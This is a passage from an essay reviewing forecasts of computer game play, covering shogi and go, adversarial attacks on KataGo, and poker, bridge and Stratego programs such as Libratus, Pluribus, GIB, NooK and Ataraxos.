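Shogi programs improved more gradually, using methods closer to those of chess programs. A shogi player can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so the number of possible moves stays high even late in the game. *Game Tree Search Algorithm Based on Realization Probability* explains that programs of the early 2000s could hardly compete if they examined every legal move. They discarded most moves early, using rules that took a lot of expert knowledge and tuning to get right.

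After 2004, programmers went back to examining every move and let the computer learn the evaluation function from data. The Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence* sums up this approach as "Knowledge of shogi is not required". This method resembles the one Logistello used in Othello, which Schaeffer had described in 2001 without suggesting that it might work in shogi.

Hsu (2013) reports in *Games solved* that programmers claimed in 2007 that shogi programs had reached the level of a 2-dan professional. Hsu also records that a program defeated a woman professional in 2010 and, by 2012, a 68-year-old former holder of the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in shogi. In October 2015, the month of the Fan Hui match, *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)* (2015) judged the top programs to be as strong as the top players. In May 2017 the program Ponanza beat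 the reigning Meijin, Amahiko Sato. FPCJ, a Japanese press centre, wrote that this victory seemed to settle the contest between professionals and computers.

Programs reached the level of the best human players in both games at nearly the same time. Read generously, the shogi forecast was too long by a few years. The go forecast was wrong by decades. The belief that go would take programs much longer than shogi was also wrong.

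### How other forecasters did

Many others made forecasts too. Hsu reproduces two sets of predictions, by Victor Allis and colleagues in 1991 and by Jaap van den Herik and colleagues in 2002. David Levy, a chess master who had correctly picked 1997 as the year a program would beat the world champion, gave his go forecast and his reasons in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* reported that Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of Deep Blue, proposed in 2007 to master go with the brute-force approach that had worked in chess.

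| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Allis and colleagues, 1991 | Go programs at amateur level in 2000 | Correct |
| Schaeffer, citing Müller, 2001 | Go champion after "many decades" | About 15 years |
| Schaeffer, citing Iida and colleagues, 2001 | Shogi champion after "a few decades" | About 15 years |
| Van den Herik and colleagues, 2002 | In 2010, go at amateur level, shogi able to beat most people | Correct |
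| Feng-hsiung Hsu, 2007 | Go champion within ten years | Correct, but by another method |
| Levy, after 1994 | Go champion in about 2035 | Almost 20 years too late |
| Schaeffer, January 2016 | Go champion quite possible "within a year or two" | Two months |

The two correct ten-year forecasts for go were also the easiest to get right, since "amateur" covers everyone from a beginner to a player just short of professional strength. Feng-hsiung Hsu's forecast was bolder, and he got the date right. But he expected the progress to come from faster machines and alpha-beta search, so he deserves only partial credit.

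Levy gave the clearest reason for pessimism. He did not see how programmers could extract what strong go players knew, because the players often cannot explain why one position is better than another, beyond saying that its stones have "better shape". After the Fan Hui match he wrote, "Well, I was wrong." He was right about the players, but he had missed that a network could learn from their games without any explanation, and later without their games.

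Schaeffer's last forecast was half right. In January 2016, Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* quoted him as saying of the coming match with Lee Sedol, "I would put my money on the human." He called AlphaGo a child prodigy that lacked experience, which had mattered a lot in chess and checkers. He also had in mind that Deep Blue and its predecessors had taken eight years to go from beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov. AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol in five months. It could gain experience quickly by playing itself millions of times.

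### Was the go forecast reasonable?

Schaeffer extrapolated from the methods that existed, and for those methods his forecast may well have been right. Go programs built on hand-written knowledge were improving by about four ranks a decade, and faster hardware would not have changed that much. AlphaGo surprised even people who had seen Monte Carlo tree search succeed. Google Research's *AlphaGo* reports that experts had expected a win over a top professional to take at least another ten years.

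Schaeffer's forecast of many decades assumed that nobody would find a better method in that time, and he had little basis for assuming it. His own survey named two methods on the rise, Monte Carlo simulation and temporal-difference learning. A new form of Monte Carlo simulation later took go programs from kyu level to strong amateur level. Self-play, which TD-Gammon had used to become a world-class backgammon player, then helped take them to world-championship level. Schaeffer did not connect either method with go, which he treated as a problem of collecting knowledge by hand. He could reasonably have said that known methods would take many decades and that a new one might take far less, but he gave the longer figure without that condition.

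### Strong programs that lose to strange play

In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues showed that the successors of AlphaGo have a serious weakness. They trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source go program. The adversary won 97 percent of its games, although it was poor at ordinary go. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. People can learn to use this method, and even a novice can learn to defend against it.

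In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of the training games from positions containing such rings. The retrained program handled the original attack well. But a new adversary that built larger rings won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level. Another adversary exploited a different flaw in an earlier version of KataGo, which gave away two stones for nothing and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

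For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. However, a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used for the defence, won 81 percent of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move. It did less well when KataGo searched more deeply, so the training had given some protection.

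For the third repair, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached professional level but also lost to the ring attack, so the original type of network cannot be the whole cause.

These results limit what a match against a champion can establish, but they do not undo AlphaGo's victories, since KataGo would still easily beat any professional who played normally. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie had only a few games to find a weakness, while an adversary can play a fixed copy of the program any number of times. The 1990s programs were also vulnerable to opponents who got to know them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that trains against its equal may seldom meet an opponent who plays so strangely. All three repairs kept self-play as the main form of training, so that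 explanation is still untested.

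## Poker and bridge: separating skill from luck

In 1984 the professional poker player Mike Caro wrote a program called Orac and arranged exhibition games against some of the world's best players. In one game, Orac had twice as many chips as Doyle Brunson, a two-time world champion, when a press conference ended play after an hour and a quarter. Orac lost other games, though Caro thought it was unlucky. In his 2001 survey, Schaeffer wrote that Orac was very unlikely to be as good as these games suggested, because nobody had tested whether its results came from skill or luck.

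### Dealing the same cards to both sides

Bridge players have long removed much of the luck from team matches by playing the same deals at two tables. One team holds the north and south cards at the first table and the east and west cards at the second, and the other team holds the remaining cards at each. Both teams therefore play the good cards and the bad ones, and only the difference between the two results counts. *The 9th Annual World Computer-Bridge Championship* describes matches in which programs also play a set of deals first at one table and then at the other.

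In two-player poker, the organisers can reduce the effect of luck by playing each deal twice, with the hands swapped between the people and the computer. Suppose Anna gets two aces against the computer's two kings and wins $5,000. In another room, the computer gets the same aces against Ben's kings, with the same shared cards on the table, and wins $4,000. Since each side has held the aces once, the people's $1,000 lead doesn't come from having been dealt the better hand.

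Mirrored deals, in which the same cards are played in two rooms with the two sides' hands swapped, leave some luck in place because play in the two rooms soon diverges. One player may fold a hand that the other called with, and a bluff may run into a strong hand in only one room. Even with mirrored deals, it takes tens of thousands of hands to show that one strong player is better than another.

### Poki's model of its opponents

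Schaeffer had much weaker evidence of the strength of his own group's program, Poki, which he rated "at best" a strong intermediate player. It won consistently on an internet server, but the players there bet with fictitious money, so they may have called bets they would fold to in a casino. Schaeffer accepted that these results were little guide to how Poki would do in real games.

Poki played Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards and shares five more, which the dealer turns up in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. Once three shared cards are showing, a player has seen five cards, which leaves 1,081 possible pairs for an opponent. Suppose Poki's hand beats 800 of them. If all 1,081 pairs were equally likely, Poki would be ahead 74 percent of the time. But an opponent who has raised twice would probably have folded many of the weaker hands. If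 each of the 800 weaker pairs is only a third as likely as each of the others, Poki's chance of being ahead falls to 49 percent.

Poki therefore weighted each possible hand by how likely the opponent was to have played it that way. A basic version used the same weights for everyone. A better one fed each opponent's past betting into a neural network, which could separate aggressive players from cautious ones.

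Schaeffer considered this kind of modelling central to poker. Among players who know the basics equally well, he wrote, it "can have a greater impact on success than any other strategic principle". He cited rock-paper-scissors programming contests as support. A program that chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent, so a program has to predict its opponents to win.

Schaeffer gave only one sentence to the alternative, recent research that tried to build "optimal" strategies, and cited a 1997 paper by Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer. Most of the later progress came from this approach.

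### Equilibrium play

The random rock-paper-scissors player is using an equilibrium strategy. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. In heads-up poker, where the players take turns acting first, a player who follows such a strategy will at least break even over time.

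A small betting game shows how this works. The pot holds $100. One player is equally likely to have the best card or the worst, and the other has a middling card. The first player can bet $100 or show the cards at once. If the first player bets, the second can call or give up the pot.

If the first player never bluffs, the second can fold to every bet, and the first wins $100 half the time, an average of $50. If the first player always bluffs, the second can call every bet, and the first wins $200 half the time and loses $100 the other half, also an average of $50. The best plan is to bluff with half of the bad cards. Then one bet in three is a bluff, so by calling, the second player gains $200 once for every two losses of $100 and breaks even on average, the same as by folding. The first player averages $75 either way.

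In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy only breaks even, because every choice does equally well against it. In poker, many choices do worse. For example, if the second player calls half the bets, a first player who holds the best card and fails to bet earns $100 instead of an average of $150. An equilibrium player can therefore win without knowing anything about the opponent, by losing less through mistakes.

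### Learning from regret

Real poker is much too large to solve by hand like this. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta published counterfactual regret minimization, which approaches an equilibrium through self-play. After each round, the program works out what each possible action would have earned and compares it with what its current mix of actions earned on average. The running total of these differences is the action's regret:

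R(a) = Σ [vₜ(a) − vₜ]

Here vₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in round t, and vₜ is the average over the program's mix of actions. In the next round, the program chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If calling has a regret of 30 and folding 10, it calls three times in four. The regret is called "counterfactual" because the program weights each decision by the chance that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to it if the program itself had tried to get there.

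If both players in the betting game start at random, half of the bets are bluffs. Calling then earns $50 on average and folding earns nothing, so the second player starts to call every time. Bluffs now lose $100 each, so the first player stops bluffing. Every call then loses to the best card, and the second player folds more and more until bluffing pays again. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages over all the rounds approach the equilibrium, in which the first player bluffs with half of the bad cards and the second calls half of the bets.

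### Limit hold'em

Poki's successor at Alberta, Polaris, used strategies close to equilibrium for heads-up limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. In 2007 it played four mirrored sessions against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, winning one, losing two and drawing one. In 2008 it beat a team of professionals by three sessions to two, with one draw. A side only as good as its opponents would win at least three of five decisive sessions half the time, so this result was no better evidence of greater skill than Deep Blue's win over Kasparov.

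In 2015 Michael Bowling and three colleagues computed a strategy for this game so close to a true equilibrium that further matches became largely unnecessary. According to Müller, the game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and a cluster of 200 machines ran a faster version of regret minimization for 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single processor core. The researchers called the game "essentially solved" because even an opponent who knew the whole strategy and played against it for a lifetime could not show with 95 percent confidence that it was imperfect.

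### How Libratus worked

No-limit hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips, is far bigger. The heads-up version used in research has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Two programs, DeepStack and Libratus, tackled it at about the same time. DeepStack, from Alberta and two Czech universities, worked out its strategy during play. It looked a limited distance ahead and used a neural network to estimate what each hand was worth at that point, much as AlphaGo did with go positions. Pinheiro (2026), in *Poker AI*, credits both programs with superhuman play. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, who created Libratus, object that the professionals DeepStack beat did not specialise in the heads-up game. They had an interest in saying so, but the objection is fair, since heads-up play demands skills that most professionals seldom practise.

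Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe the three parts of Libratus. The first was a strategy computed in advance for a simplified game. This game allowed only certain bet sizes, since a bet of $101 is hardly different from one of $100. It also grouped similar hands in the last two rounds of betting, reducing 2.4 billion possibilities in the final round to 1.25 million groups. Libratus computed the strategy by playing the simplified game against itself, using regret minimization on random samples of play and no records of human games.

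Libratus followed the precomputed strategy closely only in the first two rounds of betting. From the third round, its second part worked out a more detailed strategy during play. This is harder than it is in chess, where a program can analyse a position without asking how the players got there. In poker, the right play depends on which hands the opponent would have brought to this point. Earlier programs had assumed that the opponent played as their own precomputed strategy would, and an opponent could take advantage of that by playing differently. Libratus dealt with the problem in four steps:

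1. It built a detailed version of the rest of the hand, treating every combination of cards separately.
2. For each hand the opponent might hold, it estimated how much that hand would earn against the precomputed strategy.
3. It solved a modified game in which the opponent could either take that amount and stop or play on. To do well in this game, Libratus had to find a strategy that gave the opponent little reason to play on with any hand.
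4. If the opponent then bet an amount it had not planned for, it solved the rest of the hand again with that exact bet included.

If the estimates in the method's second step are wrong by at most Δ, a perfect opponent can win at most 2Δ more than it could against the best possible strategy for that part of the game.

Brown and Sandholm tested the fourth step on a small version of poker. A program that rounded unexpected bets to the nearest planned size could lose almost 1.5 big blinds a hand to a perfect opponent (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand). Re-solving cut that loss to 0.12. In the full game, the precomputed strategy alone did about as well as Baby Tartanian8, the champion program of 2016. When Libratus also re-solved during play, it beat Baby Tartanian8 by 0.063 big blinds a hand, give or take 0.028, so much of its strength came from computing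 during the game.

The third part of Libratus fixed weaknesses overnight. Each day the professionals looked for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly, and after play a program picked out the three most important gaps. Sandholm says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* that a supercomputer then worked out replies to them.

### The match in Pittsburgh

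Carnegie Mellon had made an earlier attempt in 2015, when its program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals. The professionals finished $732,713 ahead in chips, but Spice and Watts, writing for the organisers, reported that this lead was not quite large enough to be statistically significant.

For the second match, in January 2017, the players agreed to 120,000 hands over 20 days. Spice (2017), in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, describes how the match was set up to reduce the effect of luck. The four professionals, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, worked in pairs. One member of each pair played on the casino floor and the other in a separate room, with the cards reversed. All four specialised in heads-up no-limit hold'em, and they studied Libratus together during the event. They did not risk their own money, but they shared $200,000 in prizes,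 of which $120,000 depended on their results. Betting sites made Libratus the underdog, at odds of four or five to one.

Libratus won by $1,766,250 in chips and finished ahead of each of the four players. It averaged $14.72 a hand with a $100 big blind, which The Gradient's *Libratus* gives as 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that equal players would produce so large a margin about once in 5,000 matches.

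This figure implies that the luck remaining after the deals were mirrored would typically move the total by about $500,000 over 120,000 hands. With the same amount of luck per hand, it would move the total by about $400,000 over the 80,000 hands of the Claudico match. Statisticians usually want a lead about twice that size, and the professionals' $732,713 fell just short. Even an advantage as large as Libratus's would take about 35,000 hands to meet this standard, so the hour and a quarter that Orac played against Brunson was far too short to show who was better. The calculation treats the hands as independent, which is not quite right because both sides were changing their play from day to day, but the margin is large enough that this matters little.

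Libratus won with little of the opponent exploitation that Schaeffer had thought most important. Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation" it did none, because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone's habits can be exploited in turn. It collected the professionals' bet sizes, but mainly to decide which gaps in its own strategy to repair, and the repairs worked against any opponent.

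Schaeffer's emphasis on opponent modelling was wrong as a guide to beating the best players, but Libratus's win does not quite refute him. He was comparing players with equal command of the basics, and the professionals turned out to have a weaker command of them than Libratus did. Modelling is also still the way to win the most from weak players, because an equilibrium strategy gains from their mistakes but does not adjust to exploit them.

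### Six players

Most poker games have more than two players, so an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees at least breaking even. A player who follows one can still lose because of how two opponents play against each other. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm showed with Pluribus that similar methods could work anyway. The program learned by self-play in eight days on a single 64-core server, then searched ahead during play while allowing for several ways its opponents might continue.

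Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em against five professionals at a time. It won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Instead of using mirrored deals, the researchers subtracted an estimate of the luck in each hand from its result. The win was statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin than Libratus's. In a separate test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost on average. One of them was Chris Ferguson, whom Schaeffer had described in a 2001 footnote as a poker champion who had begun his career in AI research.

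### GIB and the bridge forecast

Schaeffer was more hopeful about bridge than about poker. In bridge, four players form two partnerships, and each player gets 13 cards. They first bid to name the trump suit, promising to win a certain number of the 13 rounds, called tricks. One member of the side that wins the bidding, the declarer, then plays both partners' hands, with the other partner's cards face up on the table. The early commercial programs were so poor that the world champion Bob Hamman said they "would have to improve to be hopeless". In 1990 another champion, Zia Mahmood, offered £1 million to anyone whose program could beat him.

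Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB changed opinions of computer bridge. It chose cards by Monte Carlo simulation, with about 50 random deals of the unseen cards. In 1998 GIB lost a 14-deal match to Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg by only 6.31 international match points, the standard scoring unit in team bridge. Mahmood withdrew his offer. But a single deal can be worth ten or twelve points when one side makes an important contract and the other fails, so 14 deals are weak evidence of which side was better.

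The Par Contest at the 1998 world championships was better evidence. Every contestant played the same set of difficult hands, which removed the luck of the deal. GIB came 12th among 35 leading players, with 11,210 points out of 24,000. Rosenberg won with 16,850. By Ginsberg's account, GIB lost about 6,000 points because it failed to interpret the bidding and another 6,000 on hands where the right plan combined several chances.

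On this basis, Schaeffer called GIB's card play world class and the whole program "well on the way to becoming a world-class bridge player". He added that Mahmood might eventually have lost his money. The claim about card play was reasonable, if a little generous, but the forecast for the whole program depended on its bidding, which Schaeffer knew was weaker.

Bids are a code through which partners describe their cards to each other. GIB took its code from a database of 7,400 rules and simulated what would follow from each plausible bid. The simulations assumed that the other players would follow the database too, so if it gave them a foolish reply to some bid, GIB would rate that bid highly and tend to choose it. Ginsberg had partial remedies, such as searching the database for errors in advance, but none removed the problem. GIB later lost its lead over other programs. By the ninth computer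 championship, the favourite was Jack, a Dutch program that had won the previous four.

### NooK and the missing half of bridge

In March 2022 the French company NukkAI tested its program NooK against eight world champions in Paris. According to Brogan's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, the champions played 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, each acting as declarer against two robot opponents, and NooK played against the same robots. NooK did better in 67 of the 80 sets. A program only as good as the champions would have had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of doing this well by luck.

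It is less clear what the test measured. Vanian (2022), in *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*, reports two objections from Noam Brown, who was then at Meta. NooK did not do the bidding, which Brown called the hardest part of the game, and it never played with people, who adapt in ways that a fixed robot does not. Both objections are sound. The robots were also weaker than the champions, so the test may have rewarded skill at beating weak defenders. NooK's result was close to what GIB's Par Contest result had suggested 24 years earlier, but with much better evidence and at a higher level.

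NukkAI planned to work on bidding next. As of December 2026, no program appears to have beaten world champions in a full match with bidding, so Brown's description of bridge as "an unsolved challenge" probably still holds. Far fewer researchers have worked on bridge than on poker or go, so the game may not be beyond current methods. But the methods that won at heads-up poker don't carry over easily, because they protect one player against one opponent. A bridge player also has to cooperate with a partner, using a bidding code that the opponents are entitled to have explained.

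### Stratego

In the newest result in a game of hidden information, the Stratego program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. *Nature* published the result on September 30, 2026, but Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) had released a first version, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, the previous November. An equal player would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about one time in 3,900. Stratego has no deal to mirror, because the players arrange their own pieces.

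Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers behind Ataraxos, says that methods developed for poker "definitely could not scale" to Stratego (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*). Libratus considered every hand its poker opponent might hold, and in heads-up hold'em there are at most 1,225 once a player has seen two cards. A Stratego player can arrange 40 pieces in more than 10³³ ways, so Ataraxos sampled plausible arrangements instead. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier attempts cost millions and fell short of the best players.

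AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* adds that the program used a fixed strategy throughout and that Niemeijer knew it. He could therefore look for a weakness and keep exploiting it, whereas the professionals in Pittsburgh had faced a program that was repaired overnight. He found no such weakness in 20 games, though the adversaries that exposed KataGo's flaws in go had far more games to look for one.
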